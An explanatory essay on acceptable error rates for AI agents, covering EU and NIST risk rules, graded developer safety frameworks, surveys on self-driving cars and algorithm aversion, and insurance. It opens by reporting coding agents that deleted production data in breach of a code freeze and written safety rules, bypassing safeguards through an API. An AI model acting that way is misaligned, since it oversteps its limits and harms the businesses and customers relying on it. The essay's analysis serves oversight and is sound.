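PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was at his computer when an AI agent destroyed the company's production data, but he couldn't stop it. He had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane explains that some of his customers can't operate without PocketOS's software. Railway, the company's cloud provider, later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

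An agent that rarely makes errors can still cost a company more than it saves. Suppose each task saves $50, but one task in 20,000 ends in a deletion that costs $2 million. The agent avoids deletions 99.995% of the time, but they cost an average of $100 per task, twice what the agent saves. If the company could undo each deletion for $10,000, the average cost would fall to 50 cents per task at the same error rate.

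After its agent deleted a customer's production database, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Its CEO, Amjad Masad, said this would prevent such deletions "categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything. Its current documentation describes a separate production database for every published app.

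Railway had built most of its safeguards for people who click the wrong button, and the PocketOS agent bypassed them by using the API. Railway now delays deletions requested through the API by 48 hours, during which the customer can undo them (Railway, 2026). People who deleted a volume through the website already had that protection. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, also describes a feature that lets users review a batch of changes before any take effect.

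These changes are more convincing than a stricter instruction would have been, since one agent had violated a code freeze and the other had violated written safety rules. But they protect only the systems that have them. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

A 48-hour delay works well for a missing database because the owner notices almost at once. It would help less if an agent slowly corrupted records over a month, and it would not help with leaked customer data, the most common trigger for withdrawals in Sinch's survey. When harm can't be undone, the check has to come before the action. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

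## Rules that require acceptable risk without giving a number

AI law mostly requires companies to choose the maximum error rate for their agents themselves. The EU's AI Act, the main US government framework for AI risk and the safety policies of AI developers all call for acceptable risk, but none sets a general limit on how often a system may fail. The UN's rules for self-driving cars don't set a numerical limit either, but they do name a competent and careful driver as the standard.

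### The EU AI Act

The Act's main safety duties apply to "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The European Commission says an AI agent can also be high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 9*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable".

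The article doesn't specify who decides whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, the provider decides, because it has to run the risk management process. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Authorities can challenge its judgment, but the Act doesn't give them a numerical threshold either.

The Act is more specific about the steps. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, then add safeguards against the rest, and then give users information and, where appropriate, training. The provider must also test the system before selling it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are "appropriate" to the system's purpose. So the Act requires numbers, but the provider chooses them. Because the thresholds must be set before testing, the provider can't look at its results and then choose a threshold they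 meet. Only the requirement that thresholds be "appropriate" stops it from choosing easy ones at the start.

The European Commission's *Article 15* similarly requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. Suppose two agents each screen 1,000 job applicants, 100 of whom are suitable. Agent A rejects 20 suitable applicants and accepts 30 unsuitable ones, for 95% accuracy. Agent B rejects only five suitable applicants but accepts 95 unsuitable ones, for 90% accuracy. An employer comparing these declared accuracies would probably choose A, although A is four times as likely to reject a suitable applicant. The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could make such declarations easier to compare.

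The EU AI Act also leaves unclear how much a provider must spend on reducing risk. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets "acceptable residual risk" using proportionality and ALARP, the British principle that lets a company refuse a precaution if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But Article 9 tells providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that doesn't mention cost. If a €10 million change to agent A would spare one suitable applicant a year, ALARP would let the provider refuse, while a literal reading of Article 9 would require the change. Another paragraph limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Read literally, this excludes a serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce, which is odd because the article also requires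 residual risk to be acceptable.

None of these duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

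### The EU code for general-purpose models

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, the kind that power many agents, have separate duties and can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

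A developer that signs must define measurable tiers for each major risk, such as help with cyberattacks, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it may release the model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

A developer also has to add a safety margin. Suppose a tier begins when a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer's model completes 40%. If better prompting has raised the scores of earlier models by 15 points after release, a ten-point margin is too small. The code requires developers to consider such uncertainty, along with the chance that somebody will get around their safeguards, but doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

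The code accepts risk estimates in words or numbers. A developer could describe a risk as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, or as a 1–2% chance per year of €1–2 billion in damage. Only the second description gives an expected loss, €10–40 million a year, that an outsider can compare with other risks.

The developer judges whether its model's risk is acceptable, but it has to defend that judgment to the EU's AI Office. The Office receives the developer's unredacted safety policy and, before release, a report that justifies the judgment and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Office could still disagree, because following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

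AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says the advantage of tiers is that companies must decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion when a model is ready for release. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard well beyond current industry practice. Both points could be true even if a developer set its tiers too high.

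### NIST and the international standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and lets each organization set its own risk tolerance. It calls for development and deployment to stop if the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring. In less obvious cases, the organization has to decide whether the risk is unacceptable.

ISO's standards also have an organization compare each risk with criteria it set beforehand, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. A hospital might therefore accept one serious agent error in 100,000 cases and a retailer one in 100, and both could be following the same standard. A customer who learns that a supplier follows NIST's framework knows something about how the supplier makes decisions, but not how many errors to expect.

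### What a model can do and how much harm it causes

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control. Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. One of OpenAI's thresholds concerns a model that lets AI research produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

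Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's thresholds as tripwires, which lead to decisions such as not releasing a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs more to set progressively stricter safeguards.

A capability threshold doesn't set a limit on risk. Suppose a model raises a criminal's chance of breaking into a company's network from 1% to 2% per attempt. It would cause ten extra break-ins a year if criminals used it for 1,000 attempts and 1,000 if they used it for 100,000, but its score on a capability test would be the same. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that capabilities mostly indicate that harm is possible and leave out external factors such as the number and skill of attackers. This makes it hard to work out how strong the safeguards need to be.

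Developers have a good reason to judge risk by a model's capabilities, because they can test these before release, whereas nobody has reliable data on how often a new ability will lead to a disaster. Capability tests are less useful for harms such as discrimination, which depend heavily on where and how people use the model.

The frameworks also leave out most of the errors that worry companies using agents. A model far below every threshold for catastrophic risk can still get 2% of invoices wrong. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could do so without any dangerous skill because it had a token and the hosting provider didn't ask for confirmation.

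### Grading the developers' frameworks

The most detailed assessment of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the nonprofit SaferAI. In it, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction, and governance, and each area has equal weight. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers with important gaps, and 100% on one where it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

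One group of criteria asks whether the company has defined its risk tolerance.

| Company | Defining a risk tolerance | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 33% |
| xAI | 13% | 16% |
| Anthropic | Under 10% | 34% |
| G42 | Under 10% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | Under 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | Under 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | Under 10% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | Under 10% | 16% |
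| Magic | Under 10% | 11% |
| Naver | Under 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | Under 10% | 8% |

These scores measure how well a company explains its risk tolerance, not how much risk it takes. Anthropic has the best framework overall but is among the nine companies that hardly define how much risk is too much.

Meta came first because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI's figure for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so its financial figure is more than 100 times xAI's.

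Aviation regulators combine severity with a probability, but no company did. xAI's figure covers only severity, so it would be consistent with accepting such a disaster once in a century or once in a million years.

No company set a firm numerical target for its safeguards against misuse either. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) may succeed. Such a rule would need a clear unit, such as a single attempt or a single attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

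The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. A framework that combined the 12 companies' best answers on each criterion would still score only 54% overall and 39% for risk analysis, which includes tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for analyzing these risks may not exist yet. A lack of known methods is a weaker excuse for low scores in governance, where the combined framework would score 75% but the median company scored 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have used internal auditors and board risk committees for decades, yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

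The study has other limits. It grades documents, so a careful company that publishes little can score worse than a careless one that promises a lot. It gives credit for having a threshold, even one that is too high. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Some frameworks have changed since, and Anthropic's grade doesn't cover the version it released in February 2026.

### Who accepts the risk, and who can change the rules

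In most of the frameworks, executives make the final decision. OpenAI's framework makes the company's leaders responsible for "accepting residual risks", though the board can reverse their decisions. In the version of Anthropic's framework in the study, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided. Anthropic also promised an outside review roughly once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe.

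A company can also rewrite its framework. Between two versions in 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In one threshold, Google DeepMind replaced wording about doubling the pace of AI progress with "substantially accelerating" it. In its 2026 version, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally but published a long explanation. Any of these changes could reflect a better understanding of the risks, but outsiders can judge that only if the company gives its reasons.

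California's SB 53 makes the promises more binding, with fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. It may also encourage vague wording, because a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards would be much harder to fine than one that promises to keep successful jailbreaks below 1%.

### The moving baseline

Some developers consider only how much risk a model adds to the risk that already exists, not how much it poses in total. Ziosi and colleagues call this added risk "marginal risk" and point out that developers measure it against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

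Their main objection is that the baseline can rise with each release. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the best model already available, risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though every release passes the test. The FDA's comparison of new medical devices with existing ones has a similar weakness.

Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models can also hide the harm the models cause together. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and criminals would use either one to carry out ten serious attacks a year. If one company withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to the other. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its own model adds no risk, even though the two models together cause ten attacks a year.

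Marginal risk is a reasonable guide for a company that can't influence its competitors. If a competitor won't withdraw its model, a company that withdraws its own loses customers and prevents no attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has similarly said that fixed thresholds could put a cautious developer at a disadvantage. But marginal risk is a poor guide for a regulator that can restrict both companies, which should look at the ten attacks instead.

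The AI Act and the EU code both require the overall risk to be acceptable, but adding up different risks is also difficult. Five independent disasters, each with a 1% chance of happening in a year, give a 4.9% chance of at least one, so a company could accept every risk separately and still find the total too high. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time. There is also no obvious way to add a chance of discrimination to a chance of a cyberattack.

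### Should somebody else set the number?

A single legal limit for all AI would be a mistake. Even two companies that use the same agent to process invoices can have break-even error rates that differ by a factor of 100, and the AI Act covers a much wider range of uses.

A number can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. Suppose a developer asks five experts for the yearly probability that its model will contribute to a disaster, and they answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The average is about 1.3%, which would exceed a limit of 1%. Without the highest estimate, the average is about 0.4%, which would be within the limit. The decision would depend almost entirely on which experts the developer asked. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty in this way.

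Open-ended wording lets a company that profits from releasing a model decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the FAA, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to holding them accountable. Flexible language is useful for learning, but lawmakers in the EU and California increasingly rely on the frameworks for accountability.

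The danger of false precision is a good reason to avoid made-up numbers, but not a reason to let the company judge its own risk. An outside body could decide whether a risk described in words is acceptable, and a company that sets its own numerical limit can make it very lenient. False precision is also a much weaker objection to numerical limits on routine errors than to limits on catastrophes. An agent that screens thousands of job applications a month soon provides enough cases for independent reviewers to estimate how often it rejects suitable people. A regulator could require providers to publish that rate well before it knew what the limit should be.

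## Why the limits differ, and which differences are justified

Organizations face different harms, get different benefits from their agents and pay different amounts for checking, so their limits ought to differ. Under the rule for when review pays, two firms with the same agent had break-even error rates a hundred times apart, and neither was careless. But a particular gap between two organizations' limits is justified only if they differ in a way that matters, and by enough to explain the size of the gap.

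### Good and bad reasons for a gap

*Severity* is the best reason for a stricter limit, but it explains less of the gap between aviation and driving than one might think. Aviation allows a catastrophic failure condition once per billion flight hours. American roads have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 270 per billion hours at 25 mph. These figures are not directly comparable, because the aviation limit applies to one failure condition out of as many as 100, while the road figure covers every cause of death. An airplane with all 100 conditions at the limit would have 100 catastrophes per billion hours, so the hourly rates differ less than threefold, even though one catastrophe can kill hundreds of people. Per mile, the rates differ about 55-fold, because an airliner flying at 500 mph goes 20 times as fast as the car. Severity better explains the hundredfold steps within aviation's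 own scale.

Consent can justify only some differences in risk limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tolerates up to ten times as much risk for workers as for members of the public. A safety driver in a test car gets paid, knows the risk and can quit, so a company could reasonably ask her to bear more risk than a pedestrian who could die in the same crash. But the pedestrian's lack of consent doesn't justify a stricter limit for automated cars than for human drivers, because the pedestrian never agreed to the risk from human drivers either. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarizes a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

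The same error rate can be acceptable in one place and not in another, depending on the *human alternative*. If a clinic has 238 patients with diabetic eye disease who would otherwise get no exam, the eye-screening system IDx-DR would find about 208 of them. In a hospital whose specialists catch 95% of cases, it would miss about 18 more than they do among the same number of patients. The clinic should use it, but the hospital probably shouldn't unless its specialists have something much more valuable to do.

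An organization can also tolerate more errors if it notices and reverses them quickly. But Railway, which hosted PocketOS's deleted data, used to give people 48 hours to undo a deletion while making deletions by software permanent immediately. The data were worth the same in both cases. Some customers' programs may have benefited from immediate deletion, but that hardly explains why software had the weaker safeguard when it acts faster than people and with less supervision.

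Britain's nuclear regulator credits a single computer with much less reliability than aviation regulators do because they disagree about how much reliability the evidence for software can show. The nuclear regulator doesn't tolerate more failures, since it expects a second, simpler system to make up the difference. A company that can't measure its agent's error rate is in a similar position, and so has a reason to restrict the damage the agent can do rather than accept a higher rate.

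Many error limits differ because organizations differ in who has to pay for an agent's mistakes. That doesn't justify the differences, since a misdirected payment hurts a supplier just as much whether or not anyone has to compensate the supplier.

### What a year of life costs to save

If limits differed only for good reasons, we would expect society to spend roughly similar amounts on preventing similar harms. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent premature death in the United States. They revised the estimates where necessary to make them comparable, and expressed each as a net cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life.

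| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 | $42,000 |

The median toxin-control measure costs $2.8 million per year of life saved, enough to save about 147 years at the median medical price. Moving money from toxin control to medicine might save fewer than 147 years for each one lost, because the next available medical measure might cost far more than the median. Toxin controls may also prevent illnesses that don't shorten lives. And the medians are only indirect evidence of what society tolerates, since governments may not have adopted the measures that were analyzed. Still, only very large corrections would close a 147-fold gap.

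### Voluntary and dreaded risks

The limits may differ because people care about more than the number of deaths. Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, tried to infer acceptable risk from history. He assumed that society arrives by trial and error at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes, so his method measures what a whole society tolerates. He also cautioned that authorities or dogma can influence which involuntary risks the public accepts. People may also live with a risk because they haven't noticed it or can't avoid it.

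In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants generally considered current risks too high, but accepted somewhat more risk from activities they thought more beneficial. They also rated each activity on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily. These ratings largely reduced to two dimensions, now usually called *unknown risk* (new, delayed or poorly understood) and *dread risk* (catastrophic, fatal or frightening).

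Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans. They found the same two dimensions and much the same order of riskiness among the activities as in 1978, but they didn't find the link between acceptable risk and benefit. Dread made an activity seem riskier, but it didn't significantly lower the level of risk people would accept. With only 30 activities to compare, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

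Following the participants' answers would also reverse current policy. On average, they thought commercial aviation could acceptably be 25% to 40% riskier than it was, while motor vehicles needed to be about five to eight times safer. But they also wanted skiing to be seven to 12 times safer, and they set the acceptable risk of handguns, which they rated the riskiest item on the list, at almost exactly the current level. In their instructions, the researchers called the task difficult, "if not impossible". The answers are a poor basis for setting a limit, though they suggest that public demand isn't the main reason limits are stricter for aviation than for driving.

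### Stricter standards for machines

Surveys about self-driving cars avoid some of these problems by comparing two ways of doing the same thing. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea.

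Each participant considered only one kind of car and rated a series of risks, such as one death a year per 10,000 people. The researchers then worked out which risk a given share of each group would accept. Half of the Koreans accepted one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but only one per 455,000 from self-driving cars. Averaged over different shares, self-driving cars had to be safer by the following factors:

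| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

South Korea's actual road death rate was about eight times the rate that half of the participants accepted from human drivers, so people evidently live with more risk than they say is acceptable. The ratio between the limits for self-driving and human-driven cars is probably more trustworthy than either limit alone, because any exaggeration should affect both groups' answers.

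In further experiments with students in both countries, Liu, Wang and Vincent described a taxi that was as safe as an average human driver and told some participants it drove itself. Those participants felt more fear, trusted the car less and found its risk less acceptable. Statistically, lower trust explained the lower acceptance but fear did not, although fear had more to do with people's reluctance to ride. When another 120 Koreans read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, they found its risk as acceptable as that of the human-driven one, though they still feared it more. Some of the demand for extra safety may therefore be a disagreement about facts. People who reject the car because they don't believe it is as safe as a human driver aren't applying a double standard.

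*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies in the United States with 4,566 participants in total. In the first, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. In the third, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human ride-sharing driver to be safer than only 68%.

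People's overconfidence in their own driving doesn't seem to explain why they set a stricter standard for self-driving cars than for human drivers. Telling participants about this common bias lowered their ratings of themselves by 12 percentile points. It also lowered the standard they set for human drivers, but had no significant effect on the standard for self-driving cars.

Shariff and colleagues call these demands extreme and potentially unrealistic, but about a fifth of drivers are already safer than 79% of drivers. Waymo's reported 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes would make its cars nearly seven times as safe as the average driver on that measure. That is more than respondents in either Asian survey demanded for injuries. All these answers are hypothetical, and people who have taken a few uneventful rides may ask for less.

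### Punishing a machine for its mistakes

A stricter standard would be particularly harmful if people abandoned a good system after seeing it err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on whether people do this. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well MBA students had done. Beforehand, some had seen the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some had made 15 forecasts themselves, some had done both and some neither. All then chose whether the model's next ten forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

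Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. If managers react the same way, a company might withdraw an agent that makes fewer errors than the staff it replaced.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms. Those that used forecasting algorithms made fewer errors, yet many firms didn't use them. The firms with algorithms may have been better run, and some of the others may have had too little data for an algorithm to help.

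It can also be sensible to lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person. A person may learn from a mistake, whereas a flaw in software affects every copy until somebody fixes it. This justification is weaker in the MBA experiment, where participants who saw both sets of forecasts could compare the errors in each over 15 students.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes another explanation, from later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti. People may choose human forecasters because human forecasts vary more, which gives them a better chance of being nearly perfect, even if they also have a greater chance of being terrible. That preference can make sense when the prize depends on being nearly right, as in the MBA experiment, where only forecasts within five percentiles earned money. It would be a bad way to choose a pilot, because perfect landings don't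 make up for a crash.

The aversion is also not universal. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses are normally distributed, a random person dealing with a human would respond more favourably than a random person dealing with an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance depends strongly on context, changes rapidly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. Antoniou found no aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions (*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, 2025).

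*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personalization, according to MIT Sloan. They might therefore tolerate more errors from an agent that matches invoices than from one that renews prescriptions, even if the errors did equal harm.

### Are dread and lack of consent mistakes?

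Zeckhauser and Viscusi's *Risk within Reason* (1990) treats many responses to risk as failures of reasoning. For example, people have great difficulty distinguishing a risk of 1 in 10 million from a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times as large. A town that would pay the same to remove either risk is probably making a mistake by its own standards. Linnerooth-Bayer's *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (1993) examines their broader claim that officials overreact to unlikely but dramatic risks such as nuclear accidents, and considers fairness and citizens' choice as well as economics.

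People can understand the numbers and still care who chose the risk. A skier and a person who lives beside a chemical plant may have the same chance of dying, but the skier enjoys skiing and can stop whenever she likes. Catastrophes can also do harm that a death count leaves out. A hundred deaths in one village may close its school and leave children with no relatives to look after them, unlike a hundred deaths scattered across a country. Even engineering standards leave room for such concerns. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) quotes a road-vehicle standard that defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts".

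Dread and lack of consent can be legitimate reasons for a gap, but they have to matter enough to explain its size. People exposed to toxins usually didn't choose the exposure, while most patients agree to treatment. If an involuntary risk counted ten times as much as a voluntary one, in line with HSE's limits, toxin control would still cost about 15 times as much as medicine per weighted year of life. HSE didn't intend its limits as weights for this purpose, but explaining the whole gap would take a weight of 147, which would need a much stronger argument than a weight of ten.

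The same check applies to a choice that Shariff and colleagues describe from earlier research. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of being ineffective to one with a 1% chance of being ineffective and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. The first vaccine fails to protect one more person in 100, and the second harms one person in 10,000. If everybody would otherwise catch the disease, the preference makes sense only if harm from the vaccine is at least 100 times as bad as harm from the disease. It's reasonable to think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but few people would knowingly defend a factor of 100. Developers of autonomous agents could face the same reaction, because an agent that prevents many human errors will also make some that no human would have made.

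Unfamiliarity is a weaker reason for a stricter limit than dread or lack of consent. A new system may deserve a stricter limit because nobody has much evidence about it, but that reason should fade as evidence accumulates.

### Liability and insurance

Liability changes how much an error costs the organization whose agent makes it. Suppose an error by a payment agent costs its owner $50 and a supplier $5,000, and a $1 review would catch 90% of errors.

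| Share of the supplier's loss that the owner expects to pay | Error rate above which review pays |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 10% | 0.20% |
| All | 0.022% |

The agent and the harm are the same in every row. The middle row could describe a place where the law entitles suppliers to full compensation but only one in ten proves its case. An owner who accepts a 1% error rate in the first row may care about suppliers as much as an owner who insists on 0.02% in the third does.

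Insurance turns this uncertain cost into a regular premium. Suppose one AI prescription renewal in 50,000 leads to a $500,000 claim. The expected cost is $10 per renewal, and an insurer that added 30% for expenses and profit would charge $13. A company that halved its rate of harmful renewals could save $6.50 per renewal, which would give it a reason to invest in safety even if no regulator set a limit.

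This works only if the insurer can estimate the rate. Even 1,250 renewals without a harmful one would rule out only rates above about one in 417. An insurer that priced for that worst case would need to charge about $1,200 per renewal, which would end the service. It could instead assume that the AI is about as safe as a doctor, cap its payouts, or exclude AI from the policy. An insurer may exclude AI because it has no idea what to charge, even if it doesn't think the agent is dangerous.

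Insurance exclusions for agents' errors affect companies differently depending on how much they can afford to pay. A large bank would pay for the errors itself, so it would have at least as much reason to prevent them as it had when insured. A company with $3 million in reserves whose agent did $20 million of damage could pay only $3 million, and its victims would bear the other $17 million. Once an error is bad enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. A policy for agents could protect the victims, and the insurer could require safeguards, such as a delay before deletions, as a condition of cover. But if the premium were the same with or without safeguards, the policy could make the company less careful.

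Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers its prescribing AI, and says this ensures that the system is held to the same legal standards as a doctor (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*). Insurance alone can't ensure that, because a liability policy generally pays only when the insured company is liable. Doctronic also had a disclaimer of malpractice liability, which Utah's AI office proposed deleting. If a court had upheld the disclaimer, an injured patient might have received nothing despite the policy.

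The premium would be useful evidence of how risky the AI is, because an insurer that sets it too low loses money. The number of patients matters too. Nolan reports that Doctronic expected as many as tens of thousands of patients in the first year, and John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warned that even a small error rate can do real harm at that scale. If one renewal in 5,000 were harmful, there would be six harmful renewals in 30,000.

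### Separating values from facts, definitions and incentives

Suppose two clinics use the same prescription agent. Clinic A accepts one error in 1,000 renewals, and clinic B accepts one in 50,000. One can test whether B simply cares more about its patients by accounting for the other explanations one at a time and seeing how much of the difference remains.

| What the clinics have in common | Clinic A's limit | Clinic B's limit | Gap |
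|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 50 times |
| The same definition of an error | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2.5 times |
| The same evidence as well | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 2 times |
| Full responsibility for the harm as well | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1.3 times |

Clinic A counts every renewal that a doctor would have refused as an error, while clinic B counts only those that injure someone. If one in 20 of A's errors causes an injury, A's limit is equivalent to one injury in 20,000 renewals. The clinics then share their data, and B relaxes its limit after learning that the typical injury is milder than it had assumed. Next, each clinic states the limit it would choose if it had to pay for all the harm its agent did. A, whose patients sign a waiver, tightens its limit. The two limits then differ by a factor of 1.3, and the clinics' values account for at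 most that remaining difference.

A comparison of limits should start with definitions, which are the easiest to check and can produce enormous gaps, as they did between aviation and driving. It should then turn to evidence. If people who demand a safer self-driving car relax that demand after a few years of good crash data, they were disagreeing about facts.

The last step is the least reliable, because an organization can describe its interests as principles. A useful check is how it acts in similar cases. The Utah Medical Licensing Board demanded that a practitioner reassess the patient at every refill. That could reflect a belief about what patients deserve, or doctors' interest in keeping the work. If it reflects a belief about patients, the Board should object just as strongly to doctors who approve refills with barely a glance.

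## Whether a common vocabulary for agent risk is feasible

Most of the fiftyfold gap between the two clinics' limits disappeared once both counted the same errors. A common vocabulary would have made that conversion unnecessary, but people who call for one may want any of three things. With *shared words*, everyone uses terms such as "error" and "risk tolerance" in the same sense. With *a shared form*, everyone states a limit by filling in the same fields, such as the exposure unit and the maximum rate. With *shared limits*, everyone accepts the same rate.

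An organization can accept shared words, a shared form or shared limits without accepting the others. Two clinics could agree on words and a form but still choose limits of one in 30,000 and one in 40,000. Two companies could both promise 99% accuracy and seem to share a limit, even though only one counts late payments as errors. Shared limits make sense only for agents that do the same job with similar stakes, such as two agents that renew the same drugs. A shared form is more useful across fields because people can compare their limits without agreeing on them.

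### Earlier attempts

ISO has published a shared vocabulary for risk but kept two definitions of risk itself. Managers use one based on objectives and safety engineers use one based on harm, so neither group had to give up a definition that suited its work.

Leaving "safety" and "risk" undefined is no better. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, call them empty signifiers, words that people can agree on while meaning different things. Engineers call a system safe if it has no unacceptable risk, but in ordinary speech the word means that the system won't hurt anybody. An engineer who tells a town meeting that driverless minibuses are safe may be thinking of one death every ten years, while the audience expects none. Nolte and colleagues found that the UN's rules for Level 3 cars and the EU's for Level 4 cars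 define neither word. Both define "unreasonable" risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven" manual vehicle. A manufacturer therefore knows to compare its car with a well-driven manual one, but without a definition of risk it doesn't know exactly what to compare.

American agencies have added to the confusion by using "super intelligence", or SI, following a 2026 executive order, for what they used to call artificial intelligence. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human. A foreign company that reads American guidance on "SI agents" could easily conclude that the guidance doesn't apply to software that matches invoices.

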